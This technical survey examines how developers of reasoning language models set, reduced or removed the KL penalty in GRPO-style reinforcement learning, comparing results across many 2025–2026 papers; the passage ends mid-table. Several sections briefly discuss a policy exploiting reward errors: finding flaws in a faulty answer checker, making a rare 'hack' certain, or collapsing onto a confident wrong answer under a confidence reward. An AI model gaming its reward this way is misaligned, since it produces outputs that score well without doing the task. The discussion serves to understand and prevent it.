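From early 2025, many developers of reasoning models stopped using the KL penalty. Others cut its coefficient or replaced the reference model during training. Some of those who removed the penalty said it constrained the model too much, while others said it had little effect.

### From 0.04 to 0.001

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used a KL coefficient of 0.04. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lowered it to 0.001. The paper describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model that had only learned to predict text, while R1 first learned from written examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

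DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. This divided R1-Zero's run into 26 stretches, and the penalty measured drift from the original model only in the first. DeepSeek explained that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

Clipping did little to make up for the weaker penalty. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10, compared with a common value of 0.2. A token with a positive advantage kept its full effect on the update until its probability had risen elevenfold. Clipping never applied to tokens with a negative advantage, because the lower limit on the probability ratio, 1 − 10, is below zero.

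*DeepSeek-R1* also argues for keeping the KL term in the loss. When the term is part of the reward, as in PPO pipelines, a longer response accumulates a larger penalty, which may stop responses from growing. With a drift of 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.04, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.4 in reward and one of 10,000 tokens loses 4. A long correct answer would then score less than a short wrong one. GRPO's term doesn't discourage length this way, because its gradient at each token doesn't depend on how many tokens follow.

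### Four reasons for removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats the KL penalty as unnecessary for training a model to write long chains of reasoning, because such a model can end up very far from its starting point. The penalty suits training on human preferences, where developers want to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began.

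They did not test this reason separately. They report a score of 30% on AIME 2024 for plain GRPO, rising to 50% as five changes are added one at a time, but removing the KL penalty is not one of the five. The argument is also much stronger at β = 0.04 than at β = 0.001, because at 0.04 the penalty for a drift of 100 nats exceeds the reward for a correct answer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, concluded that they could remove the KL term because their reward came from a program that compares a final answer with the known solution. Such a program applies the same rule to any response, whereas a reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy drifts. Removing the term also saves memory and computation and might improve results. They set β to zero throughout the paper, including in Dr. GRPO, their modified version of GRPO.

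This argument holds only if the checker is accurate, which developers ensure partly by choosing problems it can grade. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left out multiple-choice questions and proofs because its program could not grade them reliably. A drifting policy may find errors that a faulty checker had from the start, even though drift does not make the checker less accurate.

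Hu and colleagues removed the KL penalty because training went better without it. They compared PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a KL term in the loss, with one in the reward, and with neither. The run with neither had the best average score on three benchmarks, and its responses lengthened the most. Both kinds of penalty slowed training, used computing power and added settings to tune. In a separate comparison, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model also performed best, and trained most stably, without a KL term in the loss.

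DeepSeek's explanation does not fully account for their finding on length, because responses also grew less with the KL term in the loss, where extra tokens do not directly increase the penalty on earlier ones. The penalty may have slowed the change from short answers to long reasoning.

*Magistral* (2025), which describes the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, gives almost the opposite reason for dropping the penalty. Under GRPO, the policy moved far from the reference model regardless of the penalty, so Mistral saw no justification for spending memory and compute on a reference copy. For a 24-billion-parameter model, the size of Magistral Small, the copy takes up about 48 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and it must process every response to compute the penalty.

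### Which reasons imply that the penalty binds

| Reason for removal | Source | What it implies about the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning requires a large drift | *DAPO* | It binds, or would if kept |
| The checker stays accurate as responses change | Liu and colleagues | Nothing about its strength, only that its protection is unnecessary |
| Training is faster and scores are higher without it | Hu and colleagues | It binds and does harm |
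| The policy drifts far regardless | *Magistral* | It binds weakly or not at all |

These reasons cannot all be fully true of the same run. If the policy ends up the same with or without the penalty, removing it saves computation but cannot improve accuracy, so any improvement in accuracy means the penalty was constraining the policy. A weaker version of Mistral's reason is compatible with the others, because a penalty could cut a drift of 120 nats to 100, which would slow learning somewhat but still let the policy move a long way. The size of this effect depends on the coefficient, which Mistral does not give in its statement.

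The four papers are also not independent tests. Liu and colleagues cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero* for the possible gain in performance, and *Magistral* describes its changes to GRPO as building on earlier work, including *DAPO*.

Some projects kept the KL penalty. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the projects that dropped it, but notes that Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write GPU code, tried a coefficient of 0.001 to prevent nonsensical output but gave it up when the reward stopped rising. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), on questions about space and distance in video, recommends keeping at least a tiny penalty because training easily collapsed without one. *APO* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, reports faster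 gains in reasoning without the penalty but better general abilities with it.

Whether the penalty is useful may depend on the starting model. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter post on these papers, agrees that a base model doesn't need it, because the model has to change a great deal to learn to reason, but suggests that it could still help a model that has already learned to follow instructions. But He and colleagues started from a model that could already reason, and still set β to zero for their released models after finding that a β of 0.001 pulled the policy back towards the reference. The Llama model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* is another exception, since it had already been fine-tuned.

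### Moving the reference model

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept the penalty but moved its reference point. In *Scaling Up RL*, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, but they found that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates, so they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's internal averages.

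The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the same account of Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL). According to the survey, training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence suppresses the useful part of the gradient.

DeepSeek reset its reference model on a fixed schedule, whereas the NVIDIA team did so mainly when test scores fell or stopped improving. When the team extended its first run without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings improved scores again. But the reset also restarted the optimiser, and in later runs the team changed the data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt. The results therefore don't show how much of the recovery came from moving the reference.

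It is not obvious how a coefficient of 0.0001 could come to dominate. The survey writes out the factor by which GRPO multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability. Leaving out clipping, it is

$$\rho A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, often around 1 in size. For a token that the policy has made more likely than it was under the reference model, the second part lies between −0.0001 and 0. It reaches 1 only if the policy's probability for the token is about a ten-thousandth of the reference model's. Such tokens can make up at most about one in 10,000 of those the policy writes, because the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ averages 1 over the policy's own samples.

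The penalty could still matter, because correct and wrong responses push the probabilities of many of the same tokens in opposite directions. These pushes largely cancel, while the penalty keeps pulling the model towards the reference model. The logged loss is poor evidence of the penalty's effect. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the reward part of the loss is close to zero just after sampling, even when its gradient is large. A tiny KL term can then make up most of the loss while barely affecting the update.

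The NVIDIA team also used resets after sudden jumps in KL divergence. Those jumps suggest a problem other than a dominant penalty, which should have kept the divergence down. Even with a small coefficient, the penalty reduced the early fall in entropy compared with plain GRPO.

### A limit on speed

Resetting the reference removes any limit on total drift. Suppose that each stretch of training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty before the next reset. The first stretch multiplies every response's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, up to normalisation, and the second does the same to the result. After $n$ stretches,

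$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. This is exactly the best policy for a penalty that uses the original model throughout but has a coefficient of $\beta/n$. With β = 1 and an initial pass rate of 10%, the pass rate is 23% after one stretch, 45% after two, 69% after three and 99.96% after ten. By the same calculation, 26 stretches at β = 0.001 are equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.00004.

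With a 0/1 reward, the ideal policy stops drifting once every answer is correct, but with a reward that has no upper limit, it can keep drifting. Suppose that rewards under the original model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that β = 0.5. Each stretch between resets raises the average reward by 2 and moves the policy 2 nats from its current reference. After 26 stretches, the average has risen by 52, and the divergence from the original model is 52²/2 = 1,352 nats. The logged divergence would never exceed 2 nats, because it is measured only from the last reset. Developers would have to keep the original model and measure the divergence from it as well to see the total.

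If a pipeline resets the reference model during training, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not where it ends up. The penalty has no effect immediately after a reset, just as at the start of training.

If the reference changes with every batch, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round of updates. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch had no earlier model to serve as a reference, so the penalty measured divergence from the policy that had just produced the responses. Its coefficient was 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, but it applied to a different reference. When the reward came only at the end of a sequence, GRPO without this penalty collapsed, and its error rose during training. Limiting each round of updates can therefore determine whether a run succeeds, even though it doesn't keep the final model close to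 the original.

Resets also weaken the penalty's protection against exploits. Making a one-in-a-million hack certain takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence from the original model, but only 2.3 nats from a new reference that already produces the hack 10% of the time. In the NVIDIA team's third run, the model began to repeat answers without stopping, and the team corrected this through the reward rather than the KL penalty, by penalising responses that did not end properly.

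### Practice in 2026

Papers from 2026 use KL coefficients from 0 to 0.1. The examples below are not a representative sample, but they show that neither the type of reward nor the starting model determines the coefficient.

Liu and colleagues argue that developers can remove the penalty when a program checks the answers. Some developers have removed it without such a program. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model without the penalty to check mathematical proofs, with another language model scoring its verdicts. Wang and colleagues also trained without the penalty. They adjusted their learned reward to allow for its possible errors and used the KL divergence only to set the size of the adjustment.

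Other pipelines kept a small KL penalty. *Euston* (2026) did so when training a model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, using a program that compares the model's answer with the correct label. It describes the coefficient as low enough to give the policy substantial freedom, which made it important to test whether the model had lost general abilities. *Target Policy Optimization* also kept a small penalty in its language-model runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with exact answers.

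The starting model also doesn't reliably indicate whether a pipeline will keep the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) used no penalty for a model that had already learned from examples of reasoning with tools. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled reinforcement learning on base models up to a trillion parameters, supports keeping the penalty. In its tests on the Ling-2.5-flash base model, training remained stable with the penalty. Without it, a gap grew between the probabilities computed during training and those computed during sampling, and then the reward crashed.

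*ReviewGuard* (2026), which trained a model for scientific peer review, used the largest coefficient in this group. It kept the reference model frozen and used the penalty to prevent over-optimisation. Over a 1,000-token review, a drift of 0.01 nats per token would produce a penalty of 1, so this coefficient could restrain the policy considerably.

| Work | Task | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| *AdvancedMathBench* | Checking proofs | 0 |
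| *DeepTool* | Reasoning with tools | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Learning from a reward model | 0 |
| *Euston* | Judging statements true or false | 0.001 |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | School mathematics | 0.001 |
| *ReviewGuard* | Peer review | 0.1 |

### Rewards that are only partly verifiable

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GUI-Libra* that the KL penalty remains important for agents that operate websites and phone apps. In training, the agent sees a screen from a recorded demonstration, proposes the next action and earns a reward if it matches the recorded one. Often several actions would have worked. For example, a user can find a product by typing its name or by browsing a menu, but the checker accepts only the action in the recording. An action that matches is therefore valid, but one that doesn't match may be valid too.

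Suppose the reference model chooses the demonstrated action 50% of the time, another valid action 40% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If training makes it always choose the demonstrated action, its measured accuracy rises by 50 percentage points, but its rate of valid actions rises by only 10.

The agent faces another problem once it acts for itself. Its own actions determine which screens it sees, and these may differ from the recorded ones. Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability $J$ that it completes a task:

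$$J\ge 1-H\,C\,(1-M-\eta)$$

- $H$ is the maximum number of steps in a task.
- $C$ measures how much more often the agent reaches any situation than that situation occurs in the recordings. It is at least 1.
- $M$ is the probability that the agent's action matches the demonstration, averaged over recorded situations.
- $\eta$ is the average probability of a valid action that differs from the demonstration.

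The proof assumes that every failed task contains at least one invalid action and that the agent only reaches situations that appear in the recordings. The term $1-M-\eta$ is the chance of an invalid action in a recorded situation. Multiplying it by $C$ accounts for the agent's different mix of situations, and multiplying by $H$ adds up the risk over all steps. With ten steps, a measured accuracy of $M$ = 0.95 and $\eta$ = 0.03, the guaranteed success rate is 80% if $C$ = 1, 40% if $C$ = 3 and zero if $C$ = 5.

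Yang and colleagues then showed that a KL limit restricts both $C$ and $\eta$. If the policy stays within $\epsilon$ nats of the reference model in every situation, then

$$C\le C_{\text{ref}}+\frac{H\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{\rho},\qquad \eta\le\delta+\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's value of $C$, $\rho$ is the frequency of the rarest recorded situation and $\delta$ limits how often the reference model departs from the demonstrations. At $\epsilon$ = 0.02, the second bound allows $\eta$ to exceed $\delta$ by at most 0.1. The first is far too loose to be useful. The reinforcement learning data contains about 40,000 steps. If each shows a different situation, $\rho$ is 1/40,000, and for a ten-step task the bound lets $C$ rise by 80,000.

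The theory also assumes a strict limit on drift in every situation, whereas a penalty only discourages average drift. Its main conclusion is that staying near the reference model should make accuracy on recorded screens a better predictor of success in real use. Yang and colleagues report that their experiments support this. But the KL penalty cannot distinguish a valid alternative from a mistake, so they also reduced the size of updates that push the policy away from unmatched actions.

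## What happened when the KL coefficient was varied or set to zero

In one experiment, a KL coefficient of 0.001 pulled a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model almost back to its reference model. In another, apparently on the same model, the same coefficient changed the average score by about half a point. The two runs differed in how long the model had trained and how far it had drifted before the comparison began. Removing the penalty was most clearly harmful in a third setting, where the software reused each batch of responses for several updates.

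### A policy pulled back to its reference

He and colleagues compared KL coefficients partway through training. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They first trained it at β = 0.001, with the K3 estimator in the loss and the original model as the reference. They then continued training from that checkpoint twice, once at β = 0.001 and once at zero. In this second stage, responses could run to about 16,000 tokens, and each batch held 256 prompts.

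With the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly towards zero. Once the policy was close to the reference model again, its accuracy on AIME 2024 did not improve significantly.

Both runs began from the same weights, so the fall in KL divergence is strong evidence that the penalty constrained the model. The accuracy result alone would be less convincing, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and a single problem that flips from always wrong to always right moves the score by 3.3 points.

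The effect is surprisingly large. With such a small coefficient, a policy that has moved back to the reference model is far from the optimum, so the penalty must have produced this effect by changing the course of training.

One possible cause is that the second stage stopped rewarding part of what the model had learned in the first. He and colleagues usually limited first-stage responses to about 8,000 tokens. At the start of one such run, about 40% of responses hit the limit, and a response without a final answer scores zero. The model learned to write less, and its average response on AIME problems shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, even with a limit of 32,000. Under the second stage's limit of 16,000 tokens, writing short responses increases the reward much less, so even a weak KL penalty could undo that part of the model's drift. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

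Both runs also had an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below a target, so the entropy part of the KL penalty was largely redundant. The penalty mostly added a pull towards the old model.

### Runs in which accuracy barely changed

*iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) tested four KL coefficients (β) on a variant of GRPO. In this variant, the model drafts several solutions, then sees the best draft alongside the problem and tries again. Only the second attempts train the model. The average score on mathematics benchmarks was 69.87% at β = 0, 70.23% at 0.0001, 69.31% at 0.001 and 69.91% at 0.01.

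These scores don't consistently rise or fall with the coefficient. The run at 0.01 did slightly better than the run without a penalty, although a penalty that hindered learning at 0.001 should have hindered it more at 0.01. The differences are probably noise. Hatamizadeh and colleagues judged them small and dropped the penalty to keep training simple.

They seem to have used the same model as He and colleagues, because the score at β = 0 is identical to the one they report for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They also used K3 in the loss, so the bias in that estimator's gradient can't explain why the results differ.

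The length of training is a better explanation. Hatamizadeh et al. made one pass through 7,500 problems with eight completions each, which is about 59 batches if their stated batch size of 1,024 counts completions. Their policy also began as an exact copy of the reference model, where the penalty has no gradient. The policy in He et al. had already drifted from the reference during a full stage of training, and in a related run on the same model that stage lasted 540 steps.

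The iGRPO penalty was also unusual in comparing the policy with the reference model on prompts that contained both the problem and the draft. In the tests, the prompts contained only the problem, so the penalty could restrain the policy's behaviour there only indirectly, through the shared weights.

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a small but more regular effect. Their method changes GRPO's advantages so that training mainly suppresses wrong answers and reinforces correct ones less strongly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems. At the settings they list, 20 passes through the problems come to about 590 updates.

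| Benchmark | β = 0 | β = 0.0005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 29.2% | 28.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GaoKao 2024 | 61.5% | 60.8% | 60.1% |

On all five benchmarks, accuracy falls as the KL coefficient rises, by 0.9 to 1.6 points in total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five benchmarks test the same three trained models. A run that went better than the others by chance would probably score highest on every benchmark. With one run per coefficient, the three runs would fall in this order one time in six even if the coefficient had no effect.

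Xu and colleagues also measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The KL penalty did not raise this share on any benchmark. On MATH, the share was 96.6% at β = 0 and 96.3% at β = 0.001. A penalty might have helped, because ordinary GRPO training lowered the share on MATH from 96.7% to 94.7%.

Xu and colleagues recommend a coefficient of zero, but performance declined noticeably when they trained without the penalty for hundreds of gradient steps. Their result therefore depends on when training stops, and a comparison at a later step might have favoured the penalty.

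Their test also complicates the paper's main comparison, because they trained AGPO at β = 0 and the GRPO baseline at β = 0.005. At β = 0.001, AGPO's accuracy is almost the same as GRPO's.

| Benchmark | AGPO, β = 0 | AGPO, β = 0.001 | GRPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Olympiad | 38.6% | 37.4% | 37.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 28.5% | 28.4% |

Much of AGPO's lead in accuracy could come from the missing KL penalty rather than the new advantage estimates. A GRPO run at β = 0 would show whether it does.

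The remaining null result comes from a conversational task, Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify a secret word by asking yes/no questions. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters on this task, with and without a KL term. They saw no noticeable difference in the success rate, so they left the term out. Because they measured success on the training words, the result doesn't show whether the two policies would do equally well on new words or ask similar questions.

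Their setup also updated the model differently from the mathematics runs. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their learning rate was 0.00003, compared with 0.000001 for Hatamizadeh and colleagues and for Xu and colleagues.

### Why the length of a run matters

A simple model shows how one coefficient can be invisible in a short run and important in a long one. Let $x$ be the distance that the policy has moved from the reference model in some direction, and suppose that the reward pushes it that way with a constant force $g$. Near the reference model, the KL divergence is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, where $k$ depends on the direction. The penalty then pulls back with a force of $\beta kx$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each update gives

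$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\eta\,(g-\beta k x_n)$$

Starting from the reference model, the drift after $n$ updates is

$$x_n=\frac{g}{\beta k}\Big[1-(1-\eta\beta k)^n\Big]$$

In a short run, the drift is close to $n\eta g$, its value without any penalty. In a very long run, it levels off at $g/(\beta k)$. The number of updates needed to see a difference depends on $\eta\beta k$. If $\eta\beta k$ is 0.001, the drift compares with that of an unpenalised run as follows.

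| Updates | Drift, as a share of the drift without a penalty |
|---|---|
| 60 | 97% |
| 600 | 75% |
| 2,000 | 43% |

The value of 0.001 is only an illustration. Real optimisers rescale the step for each weight, and the strength of the reward signal changes as the model learns. But the pattern fits the experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After 60 updates from the reference model, a weak penalty still has little effect.

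In the model, when the reward stops pushing in some direction, only the pull toward the reference remains. In this example, the drift in that direction shrinks by 0.1% per update, so it halves about every 690 updates. A policy that enters a new stage far from its reference would move back toward it in this way if part of its drift earned less reward. The rapid fall that He and colleagues saw implies a stronger pull than in the example.

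The learning rate matters for the same reason. At a fixed number of updates, a very low learning rate limits how much either the reward or the penalty can change the model. Finding no effect of β in such a run is weak evidence that β would have no effect in a longer one.

### When the software reuses old responses

*Target Policy Optimization* reports the largest harm from removing a penalty, although its penalty has a different purpose. The penalty, with β = 0.04, measured divergence from the policy that sampled each batch of responses, and GRPO made four passes over each batch. A small transformer learned from scratch to reverse sequences made up of two symbols, and it earned a reward only if the whole output was correct. For sequences of length seven, random guessing succeeds once in 128 attempts, so only about 6% of groups of eight contain a success at the start.

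| Sequence length | Error with the penalty | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Clipping was active in both columns, so it was not enough to keep GRPO stable here. With clipping alone, PPO had an error of 12.0% at length 7 but 90.6% at length 9. GRPO's instability may come partly from how it computes advantages. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the four passes applies this large advantage to the same few responses.

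A second experiment in the paper, with groups of 32 responses of length 8, suggests that reusing data creates the need for the penalty. With one pass per batch, GRPO's error was 4.3%. If a pass consists of one update, the policy still matches the one that sampled the batch, so the penalty has no gradient and the run is in effect unpenalised. With the penalty, the error was 37.6% for two passes and 6.3% for four, so the penalty doesn't guarantee stability when training reuses data.

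The paper also tested a policy-gradient method with neither clipping nor a penalty. The method's error rose from 2.0% with one pass to 48.3% with four.

Groups in which every response fails were useful in this setting. Their advantages are all zero, but after the first pass the penalty on them still pulls the policy back towards the one that sampled the batch. When the software left out all groups with identical rewards, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. He and colleagues, by contrast, left out such groups to make training more stable. The two decisions are compatible because a pull towards a very recent policy limits each round of updates, whereas one towards a fixed model can accumulate over a whole run and reverse what the policy has learned.

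Studies differ in how much they reuse each batch. Xu and colleagues also made four updates per batch, but each update used a different quarter of the responses. They used a pretrained model and a very low learning rate, and got their best results with β = 0.

Responses can also be out of date in asynchronous training, because some machines keep sampling from an older copy of the policy while others update the weights. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can help stabilise asynchronous training, but larger coefficients lowered accuracy in their on-policy runs.

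A fixed reference can help here indirectly by keeping the older and current policies close to each other. If both stay within 0.02 nats of the reference model at some token position, then by Pinsker's inequality each differs from the reference by at most 10 percentage points in the probability of any set of tokens. The two policies therefore differ from each other by at most 20 percentage points.

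### When the reward is unreliable

The mathematics experiments computed the reward with programs that compare final answers with known solutions, so the policy had few reward errors to exploit when the penalty was removed. In the story-writing task of Damani and colleagues, the reward came from a language model's preferences and was more prone to such errors.

A reward for the model's own confidence would be even riskier, because a policy can get the full reward by becoming certain of one answer, right or wrong. If the reference model gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats from the reference. Without a KL penalty, nothing in a plain reward objective opposes this change, and with β = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.0012. A small coefficient could slow such a collapse, but the collapsed policy would still score well under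 the full objective.

Auzina and colleagues also based part of their reward on the model's beliefs, but the model earned this part only when an answer in the game raised its probability for the correct secret word. It earned nothing for becoming more certain of a wrong word. This may be one reason their training remained successful without a penalty.

### Equal scores from different policies

Most of these experiments compared accuracy or success rates. Equal accuracy does not show that the penalty had no effect, because very different policies can have the same accuracy. Suppose one policy solves each of four problems 75% of the time, and another always solves three and never solves the fourth. Both have an accuracy of 75%. With 256 attempts per problem, the first solves all four and the second still solves only three.

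Comparing accuracy alone can miss differences in how many problems remain unsolved after many attempts. On MATH, AGPO at β = 0.001 has an accuracy of 76.3% and GRPO at β = 0.005 has 76.2%, but after 256 attempts, 3.7% of the problems remain unsolved for AGPO and 5.3% for GRPO.

Two policies can be equally accurate but differ in how far they have drifted from the reference model, and mathematics scores don't measure whether a model has lost earlier skills.

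The similar scores in the iGRPO experiment therefore do not show whether the penalty constrained the policies. All four policies may have stayed near the reference model, or all may have drifted equally far. The penalised policies may also have drifted much less while learning to solve the same number of problems, in which case the penalty would have constrained them without changing accuracy. The KL divergence at the end of each run would distinguish these possibilities.

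Among the comparisons in this section's final table, only the one by He and colleagues includes that measurement.

### Why a coefficient does not carry over to another setup

The effect of the KL coefficient β depends on the size of the advantages, which differ between AGPO and GRPO even when the model, data and β are the same. For a group with two correct responses out of eight, GRPO's advantages are +1.73 for a correct response and −0.58 for a wrong one, while AGPO's formula gives +0.69 and −1.23. Relative to the size of the advantage, the same coefficient is therefore 2.5 times as large under AGPO as under GRPO for a correct response, but only about half as large for a wrong one.

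The difference is even greater when all eight responses are wrong. GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero, so only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient. AGPO gives every response an advantage of −1, so the reward still contributes to the gradient.

The effect of a KL coefficient also depends on the reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* and *DeepSeekMath* both used a coefficient of 0.04, but they measured drift from very different references, so there is no reason to expect similar effects.

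Even when the advantages and the reference match, runs can differ in learning rate, number of updates and estimator. Learning rates are also hard to compare across setups. The small transformer in *Target Policy Optimization* trained at 0.001 with the Muon optimiser, a thousand times the rate in the AGPO runs, but those runs used a different optimiser, which turns a gradient into a step differently.

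Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by plotting accuracy against the KL divergence that each run reached. If a larger coefficient leads to lower divergence at equal accuracy, the penalty constrained the model without reducing accuracy. If a larger coefficient leaves the divergence unchanged, the implementation may be faulty, the run may have been too short, or the penalty may have been too weak to matter.

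| Work | Model and task | Coefficients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, second stage of reasoning training | 0, 0.001 | At 0.001, KL divergence fell towards zero and AIME 2024 accuracy stalled |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Apparently DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics, one pass | 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | Average scores between 69.3% and 70.2%, in no clear order |
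| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics, 20 passes | 0, 0.0005, 0.001 | MATH accuracy of 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3%; decline in long training at 0 |
| Auzina and colleagues | Qwen3, Twenty Questions | With and without a KL term | No noticeable difference in training success |
| *Target Policy Optimization* | Small transformer, sequence reversal, reward only at the end | 0, 0.04 (relative to the sampling policy) | At length 7, error of 66.6% without the penalty and 14.5% with it |

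## What limits drift when there is no KL penalty

A language model trained without a KL penalty can still end up close to its starting point. In some experiments, models trained this way learned a new skill and kept nearly all their earlier ones, but in others they lost most of an earlier skill. A low KL divergence at the end of a penalised run is therefore weak evidence that the penalty kept it low.

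### Restraints within the training loop

Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only responses that the policy samples. A response with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.006% chance of appearing in a group of 64 samples, so training will almost never reinforce it directly. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written examples, raises the probability of every example, even those the model was very unlikely to produce.

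Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round of updates, but it measures from the policy at the start of that round, so it doesn't cap total drift. The learning rate restrains drift more directly. Adam and similar optimisers usually move each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. At a rate of 0.000001, 600 updates can move a weight by about 0.0006 at most.

With a verifiable reward, training also pushes the policy less as the model improves, because more groups of responses are entirely correct and so provide no reward signal. But a reward model's scores almost always differ slightly between responses, and GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which can make tiny differences count as much as large ones. Training on such scores can therefore keep pushing the policy indefinitely.

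### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a KL coefficient of zero. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding.

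Scores on these benchmarks barely changed as GRPO improved the model at the new task, whereas improvement through supervised fine-tuning came with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and kept only those within two points of the best trade-off for each method. The comparison therefore shows what each method can achieve with good settings, and a typical GRPO run may cause more forgetting.

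To find the cause, the researchers built a smaller task in which training could run to convergence. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for an image of a 4, all five even digits are correct. If the network starts with a probability of 18% on each even digit and 2% on each odd one, it can become perfectly accurate by raising each even digit to 20%, a KL divergence of only 0.105 nats. If supervised examples label every even image "0", matching those labels requires a divergence of 1.71 nats.

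Across both training methods, forgetting on a separate clothing-recognition task followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL divergence on the new task. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar fit for the language models accounted for 71%. In the digit task, the reverse KL that a standard penalty uses accounted for 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%.

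An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the idea that forgetting depends more on drift than on the training method. They calculated the perfectly accurate answer distribution closest to the starting network's and used it to label examples for supervised fine-tuning. The network trained on these examples forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

A comparison of four methods on the science questions suggests that reinforcement learning drifts less because of on-policy sampling, not because it learns from mistakes. A method that sampled from the policy and learned only from its correct responses behaved much like GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad responses written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

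They also proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0/1 reward converges to the closest fully correct policy the model can express. The proof treats each round as discarding the wrong responses and fitting the policy to the rest. It assumes that each fit is nearly exact and that the available policies form a kind of family that neural networks generally do not. An ordinary gradient step moves the policy only part of the way toward the fit, and in Dymetman's experiments such steps led to a collapse onto one answer when β was small. Real training therefore need not follow the tendency the theorem describes.

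### Tests of the explanation

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of on-policy sampling. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match an 8-billion-parameter teacher's token probabilities on text written by either the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy). At a learning rate of 0.00001, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At 0.00005, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the student or the teacher had written the text made little difference.

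This weakens the claim that on-policy sampling is enough to prevent forgetting, but it doesn't settle the question for reinforcement learning. A teacher supplies a target for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens the student would almost never choose, whereas a reward acts only on what the policy has sampled.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a harder test of retention in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle images and text, on five tasks in turn, from medical questions to financial charts, and then measured general abilities on 11 other benchmarks.

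| Model size | Average before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
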